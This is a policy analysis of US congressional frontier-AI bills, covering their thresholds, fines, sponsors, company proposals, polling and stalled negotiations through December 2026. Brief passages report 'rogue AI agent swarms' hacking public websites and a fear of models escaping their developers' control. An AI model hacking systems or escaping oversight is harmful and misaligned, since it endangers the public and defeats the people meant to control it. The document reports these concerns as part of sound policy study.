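Both S.5616 and S.2938 treat publishing a model's weights as deployment, so a developer could not avoid the rules by giving its model away. S.5616 also counted anyone who fine-tuned a covered model as a developer, and S.2938 counts anyone who "substantially modifies" one for commercial use. Under S.5616, a university laboratory that adapted a published model for medical research might have had to run the federal test to share the result, even if the adaptation took one afternoon on a few chips.

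The bills would have covered foreign companies whose models Americans could use, but collecting a fine from a company in Beijing with no American assets would have been nearly impossible. American businesses that only hosted such a model would probably also have avoided liability, because both bills define deployment as something a developer does.

Many Chinese models would not have met the threshold anyway. The largest Chinese model on Epoch's mid-2025 list, GLM-4-Plus, took an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, about a third of the threshold. Chinese models have since become much more capable. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model at cyber tasks and matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a rule that kept an American model's hacking skills off the market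 would leave about half a year before anyone could download a model with similar skills, which is still useful time for fixing vulnerable software.

### Why use training compute at all?

Supporters of a compute threshold can reply that a company knows in advance whether the law will apply. If coverage depended on what a model can do, Larkfield would have to test its model to find out whether the law required a test. Computing is also harder to hide than a dangerous skill, because it produces records of chip purchases and electricity bills. Epoch calls training compute "a useful proxy" for what models can do.

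Congress could also set the threshold relative to the largest existing model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* found that a rule covering models trained with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute would capture about 15 new models a year, and that this number would stay roughly stable. A stable number would suit an agency with a fixed staff. But Larkfield would need to know how much compute its rivals had used to tell whether it was covered, and a model could fall below the threshold as larger ones appeared while remaining just as dangerous.

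It would probably be better to use compute as a first filter and let officials add smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. H.R.8094 comes closest to this, since a model can qualify through its training compute, its popularity or its performance at risky tasks. The bill's vague test of danger is acceptable because it requires only disclosure. A company that needed permission to release its model would have more reason to demand a clear test.

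### Thresholds based on revenue

The 2026 proposals on frontier models added revenue as a criterion to spare small companies from expensive duties. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill counts affiliates' revenue and spending along with a company's own, so a large company cannot avoid the top tier by moving its AI work into a subsidiary.

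Revenue is a poor measure of danger, and a three-year total lags behind a company's growth. A company enters the bill's top tier only after earning more than $5 billion over the previous 36 months. If Larkfield earned nothing in its first year, $500 million in its second and $4 billion in its third, its total would be $4.5 billion, and it would stay out of the top tier despite being one of the biggest AI companies in the country.

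### What a 30-day breach would cost

Suppose Larkfield releases its model illegally on March 1 and keeps selling access through March 30. The table shows the fine for this breach and for comparable breaches of the other bills.

| Breach lasting 30 days | Maximum or minimum rate | Total fine |
|---|---|---|
| S.5616: selling a model after officials prohibited its release | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $30 million |
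| S.2938: selling a model without taking part in testing | At least $1 million a day | At least $30 million |
| S.3312: running a $4 million power-grid system without assessing its risks | The greater of up to $300,000 or twice the product's value | $8 million |
| H.R.6881 or H.R.8094: failing to publish required information | About $53,000 a day | Up to about $1.6 million |
| FRONTIER Act: failing to publish a safety plan | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $30 million |
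| FRONTIER Act: ignoring an emergency order | Up to $10 million a day | Up to $300 million |

The fine in S.3312 would have applied to each violation, and the example assumes that the whole month counts as one. In the 2023 version, the alternative to the $300,000 limit was twice the value of the "transaction" behind the violation. The committee-reported version changed this to twice the value of the AI product deployed. The change would have mattered for a utility that built its own system, since there might have been no sale to measure. But the bill gave no method for valuing a product that had not been sold.

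S.3312's fines would have applied only to deployers. The bill also required the Commerce Secretary to act against developers that broke the rules, but the clause on fines did not mention them. If Larkfield had refused to give a utility the information it needed, the Secretary apparently could not have fined Larkfield. Deployers could have avoided a fine by fixing the problem to the Secretary's satisfaction.

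The FTC Act sets the penalty amounts for the two transparency bills. In 2025 its maximum civil penalty was $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. The FTC would normally have to show that the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rule. H.R.8094 would also require the FTC to give a company at least 14 days' notice that the law covered it before taking action.

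The June 2026 draft capped fines at $1 million a day, the same as the FRONTIER Act's cap on ordinary fines. The Future of Privacy Forum thought this might be more lenient than the state laws. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, but neither clearly limits how much a company can owe for a single day.

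### Would the fines deter a large developer?

AI companies' combined annual revenues had reached tens of billions of dollars by January 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). A leading developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would take in about $55 million a day, so a $30 million fine would cost it about 13 hours of revenue. If releasing a new model a month early raised its revenue by 2 percent, the extra income would more than cover a fine of $1 million a day.

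The same $30 million fine could bankrupt a small company. A developer with $50 million in revenue over three years, where the FRONTIER Act's middle tier begins, would need almost two years of revenue to pay it. None of the bills in the table ties its fine to revenue. Doing so would have kept the penalty meaningful for a large developer without bankrupting a small one.

S.2938 avoids part of the problem by setting no maximum. A court could impose $50 million a day on a company that treated the minimum as a business expense, although the Constitution forbids excessive fines. But the minimum also applies to minor breaches. If Larkfield cooperated fully but forgot one file that the Energy Secretary had requested, it would owe at least $1 million a day until it sent the file. The bill does not specify who sets the amount or what they should consider.

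A prison sentence is harder than a fine to treat as a cost of doing business. Under S.5616, anyone who knowingly released a model after officials had prohibited it could have gone to prison for up to ten years. The FRONTIER Act has the same maximum for willfully violating an emergency order, with a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation. S.2938 has no prison term.

But S.5616's criminal penalty had a serious gap. If Larkfield never notified officials of its release, they could not start a review, and there would be no prohibition for it to violate. The company would risk fines, but its executives would not risk prison under this bill, while executives at a rival that reported its results and then defied a ban could go to prison. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop Larkfield's sales, but only after finding out about them.

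Daily fines are also badly suited to published weights. Suppose Larkfield posts its weights despite a prohibition and removes them the same day, after thousands of people have downloaded them. It could argue that the violation lasted one day, which would limit the fine under S.5616 to $1 million, even though the copies would circulate indefinitely. If it had instead sold access through its own servers for 30 days, the maximum fine would have been $30 million, even though the government could have shut the service down.

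## Who backed the more demanding bills?

Two small groups of senators sponsored the strictest frontier bills. The five sponsors of S.5616 feared that foreign governments or terrorists would misuse American models. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who sponsored S.2938, were at least as worried about the companies that build the models. Groups concerned with catastrophic AI risks praised both bills. OpenAI and Anthropic also called for federal rules but put forward their own proposals.

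### The national-security group

Mitt Romney introduced S.5616 with Republican Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrats Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats. Reed chaired the Armed Services Committee at the time, and King was a member. King also co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to develop a national strategy for cyber defense.

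The group feared misuse by "foreign adversaries, terrorists, and less sophisticated bad actors", according to the Office of Sen. Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024). King said the United States had to "stay one step ahead of new technologies". In the announcement, AI companies appear mostly as potential victims. The new review office would work with them to defend their models, and checks on foreign customers would protect the industry from hostile buyers.

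The sponsors also wanted American companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, which explains the bill's title. A 90-day review could work against that aim by delaying an American model while a Chinese one went on sale. The sponsors responded by promising a presumption of approval, which the bill's text lacked, and by stressing that the bill covered only models "still yet to be developed". On that reading, no company would have had to withdraw a product it was already selling.

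The bill's narrow focus probably made the group easier to assemble, since senators who disagree about unions, copyright or discrimination law can still agree that AI should not help anyone make nerve gas. The group lost its leader when Romney, who had not run for reelection, left the Senate on January 3, 2025, fifteen days after introducing the bill.

### Hawley, Blumenthal and Blackburn

Hawley and Blumenthal are former state attorneys general. Hawley opened an investigation of Google in Missouri in 2017, and Blumenthal brought consumer cases in Connecticut for two decades. In July 2025 they introduced a bill on consumers' data rights and AI companies' use of copyrighted works in training. They announced S.2938 two months later.

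Hawley and Blumenthal gave their reasons in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025). Hawley blamed "Big Tech companies" for risks that were growing "unchecked and underreported", and said national security, civil liberties and labor protections must not "take a back seat to AI". Blumenthal said companies had "rushed to market with products that are unsafe for the public", often without basic testing.

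Hawley also listed national security, but most of these complaints did not depend on a foreign threat. That helps explain why S.2938 counts damage to labor markets and economic competition as an AI incident, which S.5616 did not. It is also consistent with the bill's fines, which have a minimum but no maximum. Hawley's office similarly promoted the AI LEAD Act, the product liability bill from the same week, by comparing a harmful AI system to a defective toy car, for which parents can sue the manufacturer.

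S.2938 left permanent rules to a later plan from the Energy Department, so the two senators did not have to agree on them. A Republican who distrusts large technology companies and a Democrat who wants stronger consumer protection could both vote to test the models. They might have found it harder to agree on a new regulator's powers, although they had agreed on a short licensing framework in 2023.

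*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a year later, in September 2026, they asked congressional leaders for a vote on S.2938. In their letter they emphasized a different danger, citing "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites and systems, and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". This was closer to the Romney group's concern with cyberattacks, except that the attacker could now be the model itself.

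S.2938 has attracted few other senators. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page on a bill-tracking site, listed two cosponsors in June 2026:

- Richard Blumenthal, Democrat of Connecticut, who joined when Hawley introduced the bill.
- Marsha Blackburn, Republican of Tennessee, who joined in March 2026.

Blackburn was the only cosponsor among the 28 members of the Commerce Committee, the committee handling the bill. She also chaired a subcommittee, and Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggests that her support might be enough to get the bill considered in committee, unless industry opposition stopped it.

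In the same week, Blackburn released a draft of a much broader law, the Trump America AI Act. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that it would override at least some state AI laws. Blackburn's support for federal testing therefore did not mean that she wanted to leave states free to regulate AI, as many of the testing bill's likely supporters outside Congress did.

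### Outside supporters

Two advocacy groups in Washington gave S.5616 its clearest endorsements. The Center for AI Policy said it "strongly commends" the bill, and liked that it combined a review deadline for officials with fines and possible jail time for companies. The Center accepted that the bill had arrived too late to pass and called it a "blueprint" for the next Congress.

The other was Americans for Responsible Innovation. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called S.5616 "a major step forward" and the first comprehensive bill on the "existential risks posed by AI", as MacKenzie reported for the group. The sponsors had not gone that far. King's office wrote of catastrophic effects and people misusing models, but never of a threat to humanity's existence. The group endorsed the bill partly as a "launchpad" for something larger.

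Carson also praised S.2938, this time with arguments closer to Hawley's. In a statement reported in MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, Carson said federal oversight should safeguard "our national security, our families, and our workforce". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also welcomed the bill but wanted disclosure to start earlier.

Stricter rules in general had much wider support than either bill. In September 2026, 20 organizations signed the letter to Senate leaders that Americans for Responsible Innovation published. They asked for safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies", independent evaluations, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signers included groups focused on AI risk, such as the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode AI. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense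 Media also signed, as did the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage and family life.

The letter named no bill, so it is not evidence that the Institute for Family Studies, Consumer Reports or the Future of Life Institute supported S.2938. The Future of Life Institute's detailed 2024 recommendations concerned a different bill, S.3312, and asked for substantial changes to it. No labor union or religious organization signed the letter.

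Some critics of AI companies objected to federal bills because the bills would block state laws. The Washington Examiner quoted a statement that called the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 a "giveaway to the AI industry" at the expense of American workers and complained that the draft would block responsible state laws. So a group could want strict rules for AI developers and still oppose a federal bill that imposed some.

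Experts who favored testing did not necessarily endorse S.2938. According to Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said testing before release was important but "not enough", and wanted companies to report harmful events afterward so the government could learn from them. S.2938 has no standing system for such reports.

### What the AI companies asked for

OpenAI's best-known statement on licensing predates all of these bills. On May 16, 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He proposed a new federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. Four months later, the subcommittee's leaders, Blumenthal and Hawley, published their licensing framework.

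In 2025, Anthropic mainly asked for disclosure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticized a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation as "too blunt" and asked Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose how they test them and publish plans for reducing risks before release. Biometric Update noted that this was not an endorsement of S.2938. His request resembled the disclosure duties in the later FRONTIER Act but did not include that bill's emergency power to suspend a model.

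On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. It asked Congress to copy the main elements of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws into national rules and then override the states, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Under the proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them. OpenAI also called for yearly independent audits.

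OpenAI wrote that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI innovation. The Institute for Security and Technology doubted that OpenAI's blueprint gave the government enough to make that decision itself. It pointed out that CAISI would develop its test methods with the companies it was testing, and that the blueprint's definition of safety left out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. The institute thought this focus on catastrophes was defensible but convenient for a company that sells AI products. However, OpenAI did not ask for blanket immunity from lawsuits over severe harms, which would have removed one of the strongest reasons to comply.

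Eight days later, Anthropic published a stronger proposal for a testing system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed. If a model from Larkfield, the imaginary developer, failed a test because it could help a novice grow a pathogen, officials could stop its release under Anthropic's proposal but not under OpenAI's.

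By October 2026, Anthropic was circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress that made blocking a model much harder. Politico published the text on October 16. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), to stop Larkfield's release, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other agency or official could have suspended a model.

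Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved, since the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on its models in June. A court could stop officials from blocking a model for political reasons. But if officials had to prove an imminent danger, a model might be released while scientists were still arguing about the evidence.

The draft angered groups that had often agreed with Anthropic about AI risk. Evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department but would not have needed a license. The companies they evaluated could have paid them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, felt "viscerally angry". Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which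 it admitted was "not precise enough".

| Date | Company | What it asked for | Could officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | A licensing agency | Yes |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Required disclosure of tests and safety plans | No |
| June 2, 2026 | OpenAI | Required federal evaluation | No |
| June 10, 2026 | Anthropic | Testing modeled on aviation | Yes |
| Oct. 2026 | Anthropic | Draft bill with outside evaluators | Only through a court |

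OpenAI's position on who controls a release weakened between 2023 and 2026. Anthropic's strengthened and then weakened again within four months. A sponsor could therefore truthfully say that a leading company favored federal regulation, but this would be little evidence of whether the company would accept a particular bill.

### The employees' statement

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, according to Rep. George Whitesides' office in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

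This was a request for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown or a license. A company that limited its automated research would need a way to know that its competitors, including those in China, were doing the same. Neither S.5616 nor S.2938 would have provided one, although S.2938 would have had the Energy Department analyze how far models could automate AI development and propose ways to monitor hardware.

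Chief executives signed the statement, which made it hard to dismiss as the work of a few unhappy employees. But their signatures also make it weaker evidence of support for binding rules, because they could call for international tools without accepting any duty at home.

Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in response. Harrigan said he wanted to understand the technology "before the technology outruns our ability to measure it". The bill would let federal evaluators ask companies for internal figures, such as how much of their AI research happens without human review, and would add tests of a model's ability to do that research. But it would work through the government's voluntary testing agreements with developers.

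In September, some current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went further and spoke publicly about existential risks from their companies' products. Solender reported that several bipartisan efforts to regulate AI appeared within about a week. That timing suggests the warnings affected Congress more than earlier reports from advocacy groups had, though recent hacking by AI agents had already made members more receptive.

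### What the polls measured

Sponsors and supporters often cited public opinion. MacKenzie's announcement of S.5616 said that more than two-thirds of Americans worried about AI's negative effects and that 61 percent believed it could threaten civilization. Those figures match a Reuters/Ipsos poll of about 4,400 adults from May 2023, 19 months before the bill. The poll measured fear of AI and could not have measured support for a federal review office, because nobody had yet proposed one.

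Other polls included more direct questions about regulation. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked roughly 5,400 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent chose not far enough and 21 percent too far. In spring 2025, Gallup asked roughly 3,100 adults whether they preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent preferred keeping the rules.

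Gallup's question is the most useful of the three because respondents had to choose between rules and faster AI development. But someone who chose rules might have wanted a ban on deepfakes, stronger privacy law or the right to sue, and might have opposed giving a Commerce Department official power over AI releases. None of the questions described S.5616 or S.2938, and people's answers could have changed if they had heard the arguments about China or small companies.

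The polls also could not show how many people would vote for or against a member of Congress because of AI. A senator can safely ignore a view that 80 percent of voters hold if few of them care about it on election day. Voters may be starting to care more. Hashim and colleagues described a poll published in December 2026 by their newsletter, *Transformer*, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. But a slowdown is much vaguer than any of the bills, and supporters of a testing program, a license or a complete pause could all support one.

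### The coalition in December 2026

The strongest proposals of late 2026 combined both earlier groups' concerns with a newer fear that models would escape their developers' control. According to LawAI, Representative Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, wrote that the announcement of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her support for a federal bill. The Romney group had included cyberattacks in S.5616 out of much the same fear, but Trahan was responding to an existing model.

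In March 2026, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs sponsored the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which called for disclosure but would not require testing. In November they went further, joining Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, on the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials block a release. Beyer said that recent AI incidents and the "growing chorus of warnings from experts" had made action urgent.

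Maloy gave different reasons from the Republicans who had sponsored earlier bills. Romney had argued mainly from national security, and Hawley from distrust of large technology companies. Maloy said the bill would give companies clear rules, bring in "an outside set of eyes" and leave room for "Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Many Republicans accept states' authority on other subjects, but their party's leaders had often resisted it on AI.

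Jacobs likewise called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". This met one of the main demands in the September letter, and the revised FRONTIER Act and Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also left stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues called this a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. The treatment of state laws may be why Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, had not joined the revised bill by December. He had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state laws, and was still talking with Trahan that month.

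Republicans were more willing to support narrower measures. Hawley and Blackburn backed testing, Harrigan backed monitoring, and Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas had worked with Democrat Ted Lieu on a bill requiring a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Stan reported that in the Senate, Ted Cruz said he was working with Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. S.5616 listed more risks than these two.

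Of the three broad frontier AI bills proposed as of December 4, 2026, only the SAFE AI Act draft had sponsors from both parties, and Maloy was its only Republican sponsor.

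## Why did none of them become law?

Congress never voted down any of the bills that would have required testing, disclosure or certification. S.5616 ran out of time, S.3312 never reached the Senate floor, and S.2938 is still in committee. Committee chairs and party leaders rarely explained why they didn't act, so any account of their motives is partly inference. After January 2025, the most likely explanation is that Republican leaders did not want binding rules for AI developers, and many supporters of such rules would not give up state laws in exchange for them.

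### Late bills and an unfriendly committee

Senator Mitt Romney introduced S.5616 on December 19, 2024, just before the holidays, and that Congress ended on January 3, 2025. The lack of time is enough to explain why the bill failed. Reviving it in the next Congress would not have been simple, because Romney had retired, Republicans had taken control of the Senate, and only one of the four remaining sponsors, Jerry Moran, was a Republican.

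S.3312 had more time, since it cleared committee in July 2024. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, controlled the floor schedule and never called a vote. Nobody has publicly explained why. The presidential election took up much of the autumn, and the committee's formal report didn't come until December. A bill with four sponsors from each party might well have won 60 votes, but getting them can take days of floor time.

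Senators can skip that process by unanimous consent, but a single objection defeats the request. In the fall of 2026, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). Two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate.

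John Thune, the lead sponsor of S.3312, became majority leader in January 2025 and could then have scheduled his own bill. He and Democrat Amy Klobuchar instead worked on a successor, which they had not released by mid-September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

S.2938 went to the Commerce Committee, where neither of its sponsors, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, had a seat. Earlier that month, the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, had introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would waive federal rules for AI companies. Cruz's preference for lighter rules is well documented and is probably why he shelved S.2938, but this is an inference, since a chair can leave a bill alone without giving a reason.

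The administration's voluntary tests may also have made S.2938 seem less urgent. Hawley told Roll Call in September 2026 that it was good that the administration was "doing some of this informally" and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". A colleague who disliked regulation could have taken his remark as a reason to wait.

### How the 2026 talks stalled

Public warnings from AI company employees in September 2026 gave Congress a strong reason to act, but the House was about to leave for a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before leaving, Solender reported. President Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". In the Senate, Majority Whip John Barrasso saw no solution that would get a vote, and several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation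 in depth at their policy lunch that week.

The Thune–Klobuchar bill had the best chance. Disagreements over how far it should go had returned by September 11, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). Less than three weeks later, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the new Congress, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

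By late 2026 Cruz, the committee chair, was helping to write a safety bill, and its terms were the obstacle. This suggests that one chair's hostility doesn't fully explain why none of the bills became law.

### The opponents' case

Opponents had little reason to campaign against S.5616, which existed for two weeks. Most of their public arguments are about AI regulation in general, and many date from 2026.

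Their most common argument concerns China. Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose "our edge to China", and that companies that wanted to slow down could do so themselves. In a post that Solender cited, Trump wrote that China's president had promised not to hinder AI. Vice President JD Vance had argued similarly in Paris in February 2025, warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry".

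None of the main bills would have imposed a moratorium, but delaying releases could still have reduced the American lead over China. If every American release had waited out the full 90-day review in S.5616, the delay would have erased almost half of the roughly six-month lead that the best closed models had over Chinese open-weight ones at cyber tasks in October 2026. The loss would not have grown with each release, however, because developers could have trained their next model while officials reviewed the last. The bill's supporters could add that a lead matters little if China can steal the model weights, which S.5616 would have required developers to protect.

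The China argument is strongest against licensing. At a Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, 2025, Cruz asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, how requiring prior government approval would affect America's chances in the AI race. Altman, who had asked the Senate for a licensing agency two years earlier, said it would be "disastrous". S.2938, which was introduced that September, would not have required approval.

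Opponents also say that large companies can afford legal costs that would put a startup out of business. Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, founded a caucus in September 2026 to give small AI businesses a say in federal rules. Subramanyam also wants binding rules for the biggest developers, and sponsored the FRONTIER Act to create them.

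This objection doesn't apply to startups that build small models from scratch, because the 10^26 threshold would have exempted them, but S.5616 would also have covered startups that fine-tune a large model. The sponsors could have fixed this with a short exemption for minor changes to a model.

Another objection was that Congress would be writing rules before anyone understood the risks. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who rejected Trump's "hoax" label, wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, after which Congress "could codify some of them". AI companies know their models best, but a company that adopts an expensive precaution while its rivals don't may lose customers, so companies may choose rules that cost them little. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called instead for "independent testing and real safeguards".

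This objection has more force against S.5616 than against S.2938, which put testing before permanent standards.

Trump also argued that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 support that claim.

### Lobbying and election money

AI companies were lobbying more by the time Romney's group wrote its bill. According to their federal disclosures, OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic spent $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $24 million. Lobbyists must disclose which issues and bills they worked on, but not which side they took or how much they spent on each bill. The totals therefore can't show that lobbying stopped S.5616 or S.3312.

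Advocates of stricter rules lobbied too. In the week that Representative Lori Trahan released the June 2026 draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation started an advertising campaign in her home state, Massachusetts, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws, Roll Call reported.

Election spending was much larger. AI super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Most of it came from two rival networks:

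- Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors.
- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

The most expensive contest between Leading the Future and Public First was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally.

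In November, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. Republicans did badly across the country for many reasons, so Public First overstated the results when it called them a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

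The results are also weak evidence of how well AI money persuades voters. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked the groups' spending up to late October. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to the summary of that analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this broke federal disclosure rules. If so, the public record of where the money went is incomplete.

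Leading the Future started in August 2025, after both S.5616 and S.3312 had lapsed, so its money can't explain their failure. The money could plausibly have made members wary of S.2938 and the 2026 bills, especially after they saw millions of dollars go into defeating Bores, but no member of Congress is on record as withholding support for that reason.

### State laws as the price of federal rules

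Negotiations over AI safety came to focus mainly on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The early preemption proposals offered supporters of safety rules nothing in return.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal safety duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | No enforcement for ten years | None |
| Dec. 2025 | Trump's executive order | Lawsuits and pressure through funding | None |
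| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Safety plans, audits, incident reports |
| Sept. 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Overrides state AI laws | Duty of care, power to block some models |
| Nov.–Dec. 2026 | SAFE AI Act draft, MONITOR Act, revised FRONTIER Act | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Government or outside evaluation, power to block models |

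The House passed the moratorium on May 22, 2025 as part of a large tax and spending bill. Such a budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so the moratorium could avoid the 60-vote threshold. Its provisions must concern federal money, so Cruz's version tied the moratorium to broadband grants. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on the use of musicians' voices. She briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version, then withdrew and moved to delete the whole provision.

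The Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to delete the moratorium, with only Tillis voting against deletion. Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than that margin suggests, because its supporters, including Cruz, voted to remove it once they had lost. But the vote showed that Republican leaders could not pass preemption on its own, even in a bill that needed no Democratic votes. They tried again that autumn to add it to the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December.

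Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband money. The order also called for a proposal asking Congress to create a national framework that would override conflicting state laws, except on subjects such as child safety. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so companies that wanted certainty still needed Congress to act.

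Developers also had more reason to want a single set of federal rules by the end of 2025, because California and New York both had frontier AI laws by then and following one set of rules would be easier than following several. Democrats who wanted federal rules needed Republican votes in both chambers, and Republican leaders wanted preemption of state laws more than anything else in an AI bill. Nobody formally offered to trade one for the other, but such a trade is the best explanation for why the June 2026 draft combined federal rules with preemption.

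That draft would override only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models and leave states free to regulate how people use them. The accompanying summary from Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said this would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states.

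House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft on the day it came out. In a statement quoted in Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), the commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not be a basis for productive talks. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American labor unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the preemption. Representative Ted Lieu of California, one of the commission's three leaders, said the commission spoke only for itself, not for the party's leadership.

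The draft did not satisfy the other side either, although it offered to override state laws. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, supported the effort in general but complained to Roll Call of an "aggressive auditing regime" that could expose trade secrets. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, the Republican leader whose agreement the sponsors most needed, favored preemption. But he planned to look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for a bill, not to Representative Jay Obernolte, the draft's Republican author.

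The Senate faced the same disagreement. Stan reported that the negotiators' September draft would also override state AI laws. Cantwell, who was not part of the talks at that stage, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

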